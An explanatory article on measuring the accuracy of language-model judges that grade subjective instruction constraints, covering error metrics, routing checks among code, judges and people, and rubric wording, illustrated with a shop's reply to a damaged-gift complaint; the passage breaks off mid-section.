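# Grading subjective instructions with language-model judges and human review

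## Subjective constraints, model judges and how their accuracy is measured

Instructions to a language model usually include constraints, which are requirements beyond the task itself. A request for a product description, for example, may also set a length, rule out certain words and ask for a friendly tone. Grading a response means deciding whether it meets each constraint. A short program can check some constraints. Others require judgment, and a second language model, called the judge, now usually grades these by comparing the response with a written list of criteria, while people review part of its work. How far the scores can be trusted depends on how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, so most of what follows is about measuring its errors.

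### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is one that a program can check, such as a word limit or valid JSON (a standard data format), while a soft constraint needs judgement. *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, classing "output in JSON format" as hard and "maintain a professional tone" as soft. Other papers call the two kinds "verifiable" and "unverifiable".

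"Hard" and "soft" have a second use in this literature. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 820 instructions with up to five added constraints each. Its "hard satisfaction rate" is the share of instructions for which a response meets every constraint, and its "soft satisfaction rate" is the average share of individual constraints met. Neither term indicates whether a program or a reader checks the constraints.

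Programs can misjudge even hard constraints. The best-known collection of these constraints is IFEval, for which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts using 25 types of program-checkable instruction. One of their examples tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that produce the bold type make a plain text match fail, and the program reports a violation that no human reader would. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser check that strips such marks and also tries dropping the first or last line of the response. The looser check occasionally passes a response that breaks the instruction, for example when deleting the first line brings an overlong response under its word limit. These errors are minor because they come only from the code,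 and everyone agrees on what a word limit means.

With soft constraints the meaning itself is in doubt. Three kinds matter most here.

Tone is the most familiar. FollowBench files it under style, together with sentiment, formality and empathy.

Relevance means staying on the question. It is a constraint when an instruction explicitly requires it, although FollowBench has no category for it and evaluators have more often treated it as part of overall quality, along with helpfulness and depth.

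A situational constraint depends on circumstances: who is asking, what has happened, which policy applies. FollowBench does have a category of situation constraints, which Jiang and colleagues define as backgrounds that "implicitly guide the appropriate answer". In their example someone asks how to be more productive while working from home, and then mentions a small child in the house. Advice to block out eight silent hours was fine before that detail and is useless after it. (Their category is wider than the one meant here, since it also takes in mathematical word problems and coding tasks, which often have one right answer.)

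### The complaint about a damaged gift

One example will serve throughout. A customer writes to an online shop that a gift she ordered arrived damaged, and asks how to get a refund. She is upset. The shop uses a language model to draft the reply, under these instructions:

| Constraint on the reply | Kind |
| --- | --- |
| Stay under 120 words | Hard |
| Quote the order number | Hard |
| Sound sorry without grovelling | Soft (tone) |
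| Answer only what the customer asked | Soft (relevance) |
| Offer no new product to an upset customer | Soft (situational) |

A curt reply breaks the tone constraint, and so does one that apologises in every sentence. To check the last constraint, a grader has to judge whether this customer is upset and whether the reply offers her something new. If she had written cheerfully to ask about gift wrapping, suggesting a matching card would have been good service. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Surge AI, calls constraints of this sort conditional because they apply only in certain circumstances. It also includes implicit constraints, which nobody writes down. For example, a sensible employee would probably avoid selling to this customer even if the shop had forgotten to say so.

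### Why neither programs nor people are enough

IFEval's programs can count words and look for an order number, but they would pass a 90-word reply that quotes the number, blames the customer for careless unpacking and advertises a sturdier vase. Mehta and colleagues similarly complain that incoherent nonsense can pass the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out tone because they thought the standard for an instruction like "write with a funny tone" was too unclear to test objectively. A newer benchmark, IFBench, has 58 constraint types but still checks all of them with code, so it does not cover instructions that code cannot verify. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFBench for the instructions that code can check and FollowBench with a model judge for those it cannot.

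People can judge tone, but there is too much for them to grade easily. Zhou and colleagues call human evaluation expensive, slow and "not objectively reproducible". The public test set of Mehta and colleagues has only 75 prompts, but these have 1,559 criteria in total, and the leaderboard lists 18 models. Grading one response per model and prompt therefore requires 28,062 decisions. Assuming each takes one minute, which is fast, that is about 470 hours of reading for each new batch of models of that size.

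Training needs far more verdicts, because the training program repeatedly scores several candidate responses to every instruction. Zeng and colleagues trained on a set of 22,000 instances in which 77.7% of the constraints were soft. One of their largest judges, with 32 billion parameters, took roughly a third of a second per response, which was about 11 times as long as the rule checker needed but far quicker than any person. So code can check the first two constraints on the shop's reply, a judge can check most of the rest, and people can review a sample.

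### A judge's errors in one table

For each constraint, the judge receives a criterion, which is a written question or statement such as "The reply does not offer the customer a new product". All the criteria for one response form its rubric. The judge returns a verdict of satisfied or violated on each criterion. To measure the judge's accuracy, people independently grade the same criteria, and their decisions, called human labels, are the reference for checking the verdicts. A sample graded by both the judge and people is called a calibration set.

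Suppose a calibration set contains 1,000 criteria. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: violated | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: satisfied | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| People: violated | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The lopsided split is realistic. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints on responses from a small open model, and 555 (85%) were fully satisfied. They chose a small model because stronger ones break fewer constraints, so the split would probably be even more lopsided with a leading model.

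The judge and the people agree on 760 + 120 = 880 criteria, or 88%, but the second row shows that the judge passed 80 of the 200 violations people found, or 40%. If the shop's reply does push a new vase on the upset customer, and the judge catches violations of that criterion at its average rate, there is a 40% chance that it will miss this one.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's accuracy on each row separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly satisfied criteria that the judge marks satisfied, here 760/800 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of truly violated criteria that the judge marks violated, here 120/200 = 0.60. These definitions treat "satisfied" as the positive result. Many papers on safety treat a violation as positive, which swaps the two names, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

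Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here (0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 0.775. It is useful because it gives a low score to a judge that marks everything satisfied. On this calibration set, that judge agrees with people 80% of the time, only eight points less than the real judge. But its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

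### Cohen's kappa, step by step

Another way to discount easy agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain "chance" here with a pair of unfair coins. Each rater tosses a coin in place of reading the case, and each coin is weighted to match how often that rater gives each verdict. For the table above:

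1. Observed agreement is 880/1,000 = 0.88.
2. People mark 800 criteria satisfied, a rate of 0.80. The judge marks 840 satisfied, a rate of 0.84.
3. Two coins with those weights would both land on "satisfied" with probability 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672, and both on "violated" with probability 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.704.
4. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be above chance: (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704) = 0.176/0.296, or about 0.59.

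A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than the coins. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest reading the figure as disagreement, which many people find easier. The judge and the people disagree on 12% of the criteria, where the coins would disagree on 29.6%, so about 41% of the chance disagreement remains. (That this is close to the 40% of missed violations is a coincidence.)

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper mostly from Meta, against using kappa to choose a judge, because it measures whether two raters are consistent with each other rather than whether the judge is right. Their argument is plainly correct for a word limit, but less clearly so for "sound sorry without grovelling", where the reference is itself the opinion of a few people. For such an instruction, it is useful to compare the kappa between the judge and a person with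 the kappa between two people. Unlike kappa, sensitivity and specificity do not treat the two raters equally, because they take the human label as the truth.

Papers on judges also often report macro-F1. The F1 score for one verdict is twice the number of times the judge and people both gave it, divided by the number of times the judge gave it plus the number of times people did. For "satisfied" that is 1,520/1,640 = 0.93, and for "violated" 240/360 = 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, here 0.80. The rarer verdict counts for half of this average, so a judge that handles it poorly can score much lower on macro-F1 than on raw agreement. With a third label for partial compliance, the judges that Lee and colleagues tested scored 0.77 to 0.86 on accuracy and 0.44 to 0.64 on macro-F1.

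### The same judge on easier responses

Agreement, kappa and macro-F1 share a defect. All of them move when the proportion of violations in the sample changes, even if the judge stays exactly the same. Keep sensitivity at 0.95 and specificity at 0.60, and vary only how many of the 1,000 criteria are violated:

| Violated criteria | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
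| 500 | 77.5% | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.775 |
| 200 | 88.0% | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| 40 | 93.6% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

In every row the judge misses 40% of the violations. If a team switched to a better drafting model, there would be fewer violations to find, so the judge's agreement would rise towards 94% even as its kappa fell. The team might conclude from the agreement figure that the judge had improved.

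This can lead to the wrong choice of judge. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that graded the same 1,000 samples, of which 83 were violations. The first caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and higher macro-F1, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy because judges are mostly used to compare models. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the difference it reports between their pass rates is on average the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the judge in the table the multiplier is 0.55, so a real gap of 10 points shows up as 5.5. Balanced accuracy is this multiplier plus 1, divided by 2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy also shrinks differences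 least. In 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and the margins may well differ among judges that anyone would seriously consider. The algebra holds regardless of how good the judges are, but it requires equal error rates on both models, and Collot and colleagues note that a judge which favours responses from its own model family violates this assumption.

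Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of mistake a judge makes. If the two rates were swapped, giving a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, balanced accuracy would still be 0.775. That judge would miss only 10 of the 200 violations, but it would fail 320 criteria that the responses had satisfied. A shop worried about insulting its customers might prefer this judge, but it would not suit a shop with nobody free to recheck rejected drafts. The two rates therefore need to be reported separately, alongside any single summary score.

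Sensitivity and specificity also need a margin of error. Vanbelle and colleagues found that agreement studies in fetal heart monitoring seldom report one. Specificity is the less certain of the two because it is estimated only from the violated criteria. With 200 violated criteria, a measured specificity of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.67 if the verdicts are independent. A calibration set of 100 criteria with the same split would contain 20 violations, and the interval would run from just under 0.4 to just over 0.8.

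## Dividing an instruction among code, a model and a person

Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge's verdicts on the criteria it receives. Routing is the earlier step of turning the instruction into a list of criteria and choosing whether a program, a judge or a person checks each one. Some routing mistakes don't appear in the judge's error rates, because a constraint that nobody turned into a criterion gets no verdict.

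### Routing the reply about the damaged gift

Routing takes five steps, which the shop's instructions can illustrate.

1. List the constraints. The shop wrote five, but a sixth goes without saying: the reply has to explain how to get a refund. "Answer only what the customer asked" does not cover this, since a reply that answers nothing also contains nothing superfluous.
2. Split any constraint that makes two demands. "Sound sorry without grovelling" becomes one criterion about sounding sorry and another about grovelling. "Offer no new product to an upset customer" becomes a condition (she is upset) and a requirement (no new product).
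3. Decide which criteria a program can settle. Here these are the word limit and the order number, though the second needs access to the shop's records.
4. Send most of the rest to a judge, with whatever it needs to decide them. The reply alone does not show whether the customer is upset, so the judge also needs her message.
5. Keep some for people, such as criteria that depend on the shop's own taste.

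| Criterion | Checker | Material needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reply is under 120 words | Program | Reply |
| The reply contains the order number | Program | Reply, order record |
| The reply explains how to get a refund | Judge | Reply, customer's message |
| The reply sounds sorry | Judge | Reply |
| The reply does not grovel | Person at first, later a judge | Reply, past replies the shop liked |
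| The reply covers nothing she did not ask about | Judge | Reply, customer's message |
| The customer is upset | Judge, or a person if unclear | Customer's message |
| If she is upset, the reply offers no new product | Judge | Reply |

Whether the customer is upset depends only on her message, so one verdict covers every draft reply to it. The shop can also reuse the same list for thousands of complaints, which makes it cheap for a person to read the list through once before any grading starts. (Wording the criteria so that a judge and a person read them the same way is a separate job.)

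### From fixed checks to yes/no questions

IFEval avoids most of this work. Zhou and colleagues built its prompts from templates such as "Answer with at least {N} words", so each check existed before its prompt and nobody had to extract it from the text. They also removed prompts with clashing constraints, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a model trained partly with IFEval's checker, shows the data the checker receives. In its example, a request for tips on managing stress comes with two identifiers, one for a bullet list with the value 3 and one for a word count with the value 100. The checker returns true or false for each.

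Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, took the opposite approach and left every constraint to a reader, human or model. Their benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions. For its harder half, one expert wrote the questions and a second checked them until both agreed that each was clear and asked only one thing. The score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

DRFR = Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

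Here mᵢ is the number of questions for instruction i, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer to its j-th question is yes and 0 if it is no. Small slips count as a no, so if the instruction asks for ten one-sentence reviews and one of them has two sentences, the answer to the question about review length is no.

Because the ratio pools all the questions, instructions with more questions count more. If one response satisfies all 3 criteria of its instruction and another satisfies 4 of 8, the ratio is 7/11, or 64%, while the average of the two separate scores is 75%. In InFoBench, the harder half of the instructions has 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, and so about 69% of the weight in the score.

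Splitting up instructions seems to help people agree. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 instructions, both with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and with the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues used each set of grades to decide which of two responses was better, or whether they tied. The experts' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.28 with overall marks and 0.53 with questions. The experts always gave the overall mark first, so some of the improvement may come from having already seen the responses.

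A ratio also doesn't show which criteria failed. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) use rules to check hard constraints and a judge for soft ones, and note that two responses can earn the same average while breaking different constraints. A sympathetic reply of 125 words and a 90-word reply that advertises a vase might each fail only one of the shop's criteria, but the shop would much rather send the first.

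### Combining rules with a judge

The next designs divided the criteria between code and a model. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 hand-written yes/no questions. If a rule can settle a question, a model copies out the relevant part of the response and the rule checks it. Otherwise, the model answers the question.

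ComplexBench also records which questions depend on others. In a chain of tasks, the questions about a later task depend on the answers for the one before it. Where an instruction says "if A, do this, otherwise do that", the questions about the chosen branch depend on whether the response took the right branch. The final result for question q is:

r′(q) = r(q) ∧ r(p₁) ∧ r(p₂) ∧ …

The p's are the questions that q depends on, and ∧ means "and", so a single no among them turns q into a no.

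On the shop's list, a cold reply with no apology earns half the marks for tone if the two halves of the tone constraint are scored separately, because it does not grovel. It earns none if the grovelling criterion depends on the apology. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such dependencies on 500 pairs of responses, where people had chosen the better response or called a tie. Scores from their method matched the people's choice 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% without dependencies and 51.2% for a judge giving marks out of ten. The drawback is that one wrong "no" from the judge can now fail several criteria at once.

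All of these benchmarks use instructions written or adapted for testing. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, started instead from the system prompts of 50 working AI agents, including the coding tool Cursor. These instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, too long for a model to extract every constraint reliably in one pass. Qi and colleagues therefore split each prompt into self-contained blocks and had GPT-4o extract the constraints from each. They then filled in details spread over several blocks, and people checked all 8,415 constraints against the original text. GPT-4o also proposed how to check each constraint and wrote any code needed, and people reviewed this work too.

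AgentIF checks each constraint with code, a model, or both in turn. For "The abstract should be no less than 100 words", a model finds the abstract and code counts its words. Before checking a constraint, the grader determines whether its condition holds and drops the constraint if it does not.

### What the division gains

Wen and colleagues compared verdicts on single questions with human answers. Rules raised agreement from 82.0% to 95.4% on the questions that rules could settle. Agreement on open-ended questions stayed at 86.3% because the same model answered them with or without rules. Only 17% of the questions suited a rule, so overall agreement rose less, from 85.6% to 87.8%.

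Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, ran a sharper comparison. They gave each checker an instruction and two responses and asked which response followed the instruction better. The hard and soft columns below cover pairs in which the worse response broke only constraints of that kind. (The test set is called IFBench, but it is not the code-checked benchmark of that name. Two groups used the name in 2025.)

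| Checker | Hard | Soft | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only, Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Judge only, QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Most of these figures are below the 50% that guessing would give, probably because a checker got no credit when it scored both responses equally. Code often scores them equally on soft constraints, where it has little to measure. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing checkers than as error rates. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, beat the larger Qwen2.5-72B, but neither could count well enough to replace code. Both models are old, and a current judge would probably narrow the gap with code on hard constraints. Adding code left the figure for soft constraints unchanged at 48.1%.

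Peng and colleagues also trained a model, TULU 3 SFT, with each kind of checker supplying the reward. On CFBench, a benchmark with a wide range of constraint types, the model scored 63% before training, 72% after training with the combined checker and 59% after training with code alone. The code-only model also did worse than the combined version on IFEval, where code can check every constraint, scoring 74.7% against 84.5%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the code-only reward left out too much, since most of the constraints in the training data were soft. The evidence that code is needed is weaker. A model rewarded only by the judge, and only for soft constraints, scored 73% on CFBench, a point above the combined version, but only 76.2% on IFEval.

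### Writing the instruction as a logical formula

In the benchmarks, people wrote or reviewed the criteria in advance. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the whole procedure for any instruction. Their system, NSVIF, is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network (the language model) with symbolic logic.

A model first lists the constraints and writes a formula that connects them. For the shop's reply, the formula could be:

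W ∧ N ∧ R ∧ S ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬E ∧ (U → ¬P)

W stands for "under 120 words", N for "contains the order number", R for "explains the refund", S for "sounds sorry", G for "grovels", E for "contains extra material", U for "the customer is upset" and P for "offers a new product". The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

Next, the model sorts the constraints into logical and semantic ones, which correspond roughly to hard and soft. It writes a short Python program for each logical constraint, here W and N, and a short prompt for a judge for each semantic constraint. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it before the judge takes over that constraint. Finally, Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results. If U and P are both true, the last bracket is false, so the reply fails and the system can report that the product offer caused the failure.

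Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 writing instructions, each paired with an output. The output met every constraint in 391 pairs and broke at least one in the other 429. The table shows sensitivity and specificity for whole outputs, calculated from their error counts. All the results used GPT-4.1 as the model.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
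| Judge, with two worked examples | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Judge, with an automatically improved prompt | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Judge playing three roles that debate | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| NSVIF without code checks | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| NSVIF | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The plain judge passed 347 of the 429 faulty outputs. Splitting the instruction and using the solver brought balanced accuracy to 0.84, and adding code checks raised it by another 0.11. The judges did poorly partly because GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the plain judge did much better and NSVIF's advantage was smaller, with an F1 score of 83.9% for NSVIF and 76.9% for the judge.

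However, the test favours code, because eight of its ten constraint types are logical. The other two are tone and topic, which Su and colleagues chose because they thought them the least subjective. None of the ten resembles the rule about upset customers. NSVIF wrongly failed 18 outputs, and in 12 of those cases the model had misjudged a semantic constraint.

Naming the broken constraint helps with repairs. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed and let it try again. When it was told which constraint it had broken, it passed NSVIF's checks on all nine in fewer than five rounds. It still failed three of the nine after 15 attempts when it was told only that its output had failed.

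### Where the division breaks down

Some constraints are only partly countable. For the instruction "give three short, friendly tips", a program can count bullet points, but if the second bullet holds two pieces of advice, readers may disagree about whether the response has three tips or four. The program also can't check "short" until someone sets a limit, and a judge has to decide whether the tips are friendly. One InFoBench question asks whether five hotel reviews are positive and five negative, which code could count only after a reader had labelled each review. A check that uses a model and then code suits such cases, but the model can corrupt the text it passes to the code. NSVIF wrongly passed 23 faulty outputs, and in all 23 GPT-4.1 had altered the text while handing it to the checking code. The system should give the code the original text directly, or at least confirm that any extracted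 passage appears in it word for word.

A model can also sort constraints into the wrong classes. When Su and colleagues ran NSVIF on the small model GPT-4o-mini, it found every constraint in 734 of the 820 instructions but misclassified at least one in 508. For example, it treated topics as logical constraints and wrote code that merely looked for a word such as "education". NSVIF's F1 score fell to 37.3%, lower than the 66.6% the same model scored as a plain judge that didn't divide the work.

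Conditional constraints add a second chance of error. If a judge recognises 90% of upset customers and notices 60% of product offers, and these errors are independent, it catches only 54% of the offers made to upset customers. Qi and colleagues found that models also struggle with conditions when writing responses. GPT-4o met 58% of plainly stated constraints but 35% of conditional ones. When the researchers removed the condition from the constraints that models had failed, the models met more than 30% of them. This suggests that in those cases the models had misjudged whether the condition held, which a model acting as judge also has to decide.

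The designs also differ on how to score a constraint whose condition does not hold. AgentIF leaves it out, while NSVIF's formula counts it as satisfied, because "if she is upset, offer nothing" is true of any reply to a cheerful customer. The choice does not affect whether the whole response passes, but it does affect the percentage of criteria met. If one of six criteria does not apply and a reply meets four of the other five, it scores 80% under AgentIF's rule and 83% under NSVIF's. Under either rule, if the judge wrongly decides that an upset customer is calm, the results do not show the violation. Recording "the customer is upset" as a separate criterion, and having people label it too, makes that error visible.

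Extraction can drop a requirement that the instruction only implies. XIFBench (2025), a multilingual benchmark, prompted GPT-4o to derive requirements strictly from the instruction "without inference". That stops the model inventing constraints, but it would also remove the shop's unwritten requirement to explain the refund. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that InFoBench mostly covers explicit intentions. AgentIF goes a little further by including constraints that a prompt conveys only through examples, such as the layout of a sample answer. A calibration set will not reveal a missing criterion, because people and the judge grade the same list. Somebody who knows what the instruction is for has to compare the list with the instruction.

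Finally, a code check can pass a nonsensical response. In the record printed in *AM-Thinking-v1*, the prompt asks for tips on managing stress and then runs on, apparently by accident, into an unrelated passage about the Bitcoin white paper. The checker looks only at the bullets and the word count, so three short bullets would earn the full reward even if they were about Bitcoin or made no sense. ComplexBench guards against this with a criterion for whether the response completes the basic task, whatever other constraints it meets. The shop could do the same by making every other criterion depend on "explains how to get a refund".

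## Writing criteria that a judge and a person read the same way

Even the right checker has to work out what a criterion means. If the shop's owner considers a second "sorry" grovelling and the judge doesn't, they will give different verdicts even when both read the replies carefully. Each difference will count as the judge's error in the calibration set, although the criterion's wording is at fault.

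### Three wordings of each demand

The table rewrites three of the shop's criteria: sounding sorry, not grovelling, and offering no new product to an upset customer. The first version of each stays close to the shop's wording, the second is as literal as possible, and the third describes what the shop wants to achieve or avoid.

| Criterion | What it admits | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
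| The reply sounds sorry | Depends on the reader; some would accept "We regret any inconvenience" | Depends on the reader |
| The reply contains "sorry" or "apologise" | "Sorry, but you should have opened it sooner" | "What a horrible way for a present to arrive. That was our fault" |
| The reply expresses regret that the gift arrived damaged and does not blame the customer | The "horrible way" reply | The "opened it sooner" reply |
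| The reply does not grovel | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |
| The reply apologises at most once | "We are utterly ashamed and beg you to forgive us" | A plain apology with "sorry again" at the end |
| The reply spends more words on the refund than on apologising, and never begs for forgiveness | A plain apology with "sorry again" at the end | The "utterly ashamed" reply |
| The reply offers no new product to an upset customer | Depends on whether a replacement is a "new product" | Depends on the same thing |
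| The reply names no product except the damaged one | "Here is 10% off your next order" | "We could send a blue vase instead, free of charge" |
| If the customer's message shows that she is upset, the reply does not invite her to spend money | The free blue vase | The discount, or an advertisement for a sturdier vase |

With the first wordings, two careful people can reach different verdicts. The literal wordings nearly eliminate that disagreement, but they pass replies the shop would hate and fail some it would like. A judge and a person could have a kappa close to 1 on "contains 'sorry' or 'apologise'" and learn nothing about tone. The third wordings still need judgement, but they leave less to argue about. (The free vase might break the relevance criterion, since the customer asked only for a refund. That is for the relevance criterion to decide.)

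### The smallest meaningful unit

Mehta and colleagues wrote ComplexConstraints with the third kind of wording in mind. Their first rule is that each criterion should be the smallest meaningful unit. They argue that literally applying the usual advice, which is to test one thing per criterion, makes the score worse. Among other things, they worry that confidently wrong answers can get partial credit.

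The shop could split "explains how to get a refund" into four criteria: mentions a refund, gives a deadline, gives a return address, and gives the correct address. A reply that sends the parcel to the wrong town would then meet three of the four, even though the customer might never get her refund. The reply would fail a single criterion that requires the correct procedure. Separating the apology from the grovelling makes more sense, because a reply can do well on one and badly on the other, and the shop would want to know which.

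Their second rule is to grade what the user intends. Before writing any criteria, the criteria writer reads several model responses and restates in their own words what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. Criteria based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. A Surge AI company post adds a programming example, in which a user asks for the last three characters of each filename in order to get the file extensions. A response that returns exactly three characters follows the request but gets the wrong extension for files ending in ".jpeg" or ".c".

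A rubric author has to interpret the intent behind an instruction and can get it wrong. In ComplexConstraints, a second expert independently reviews every rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Mehta and colleagues also put the correct answer into factual criteria, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on its own knowledge. For the shop, the criterion would state the actual refund procedure.

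### The calibration loop

The author then tests each criterion on the judge:

1. The author drafts the criterion and grades a reference response by hand.
2. The judge grades the same response.
3. If the verdicts differ, the author checks whether the wording is ambiguous and revises it.
4. Once they agree, the author edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too.

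One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. Both words start with h, but few readers of poetry would call that alliteration. The author changed the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, meaning the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. The judge and the author then agreed on both the original and the edited poem.

The last step matters because a judge that marks everything satisfied would pass the first three whenever the reference response is good. The shop could start with a reply that offers a free replacement, which should satisfy the criterion about spending money. Adding "our sturdier vase is only £30" should change the verdict from satisfied to violated.

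A single flip is still a weak test. The judge in the first calibration table misses 40% of violations, yet on average it would correctly grade both a satisfied example and a violated one 57% of the time. Five different violations would be a much harder test, since the judge would catch all five only 8% of the time if its errors were independent. The author's edits may also be more blatant than the violations a drafting model produces.

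Mehta and colleagues do not measure how much the loop improves agreement with people, so their evidence is indirect. A small model trained on about 900 of their prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, went from satisfying 57.9% of criteria on held-out prompts to 73.4%. This came from one training run, and they leave open which of their design decisions made the difference. They also have a commercial interest, since all of them work for Surge AI, which can sell expert-written rubrics to customers for evaluation and training, according to Sacra's *Human Rubrics Boost RL 13%*. They count a gain of 8.4 points on the benchmark AdvancedIF as transfer to an independently designed test, but according to the company's post, Surge helped Meta build it. The advice about wording seems sound and is easy to try on one's own criteria, but the training results are little evidence of whether it works for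 the reasons given.

### Criteria that change while people grade

The loop assumes that the author knows the right verdict. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people often work out the right verdict only as they grade. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile, the user gives a sample of outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

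Nine practitioners tried it, mostly on a prompt that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. As they graded, they changed both their list of criteria and how they defined them, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. One of them said that while grading they had found rules that were not in the prompt. A participant who had started with the criteria regretted it and said, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

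Nine people are too few to show how common drift is, but when it happens, it makes the labels in a calibration set inconsistent. Suppose the shop's owner first counts any second apology as grovelling. After 30 replies she reads one where "sorry again" sounds natural, and she relaxes the rule. Her first 30 labels still follow the old rule, so a judge that follows the new wording will appear to make errors on them. She should use one batch of replies to settle the wording, then regrade that batch or label a new one.

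Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human input. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. To keep bad reviews out of the descriptions, SPADE generated code that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used a model to check whether the description stayed positive. On a second task, summarising medical calls, the two systems caught the same share of bad outputs. The researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, which probably helped EvalGen.

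### Edits that raise or lower agreement

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested changes to the rubrics used to grade school essays and model responses from InFoBench. People had graded everything with the original rubrics, while the judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, used either the original or an edited version. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order each pair of responses. It is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they always reverse the order.

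For the word-choice criterion on one set of essays, GPT-4o's tau was 0.439 when it graded all the criteria in one call and 0.452 when it graded each one in a separate call. Adding context and three graded examples raised tau to 0.554. On InFoBench, separate calls raised tau from 0.167 to 0.464, but adding context and examples raised it only to 0.471. The examples probably helped more on the essays because they answered the same assignment as the essay under review, while the InFoBench examples came from other instructions with other questions. The shop should therefore pick its examples from replies to similar complaints and label them for the same criterion.

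Examples can also lower agreement with people. On the same essays, Llama's judgments agreed with people's significantly less on three of the five criteria with examples and context than with separate calls alone.

Splitting a rubric helped mainly when the original was complicated. The overall rubric for the first essay set combined several difficult decisions, and GPT-4o's tau with it was 0.437. Four of the five separate criteria did slightly better, even in a single call. For another set, with a simpler overall rubric, tau was already 0.695 and most of the separate criteria did worse. The essays also differed, so complexity may not fully explain the results. Huynh and colleagues also blame strict ways of combining criteria. In some comparisons they counted one essay as better only if it was at least level on every criterion, so a single disputed verdict could undo the result.

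### Judges that agree only with one another

Human labels are expensive, so one alternative is to find the criteria on which several model judges disagree and reword those. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this with five judges from three companies. An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into clauses and rewrote the ones the judges disagreed on most, without seeing any human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

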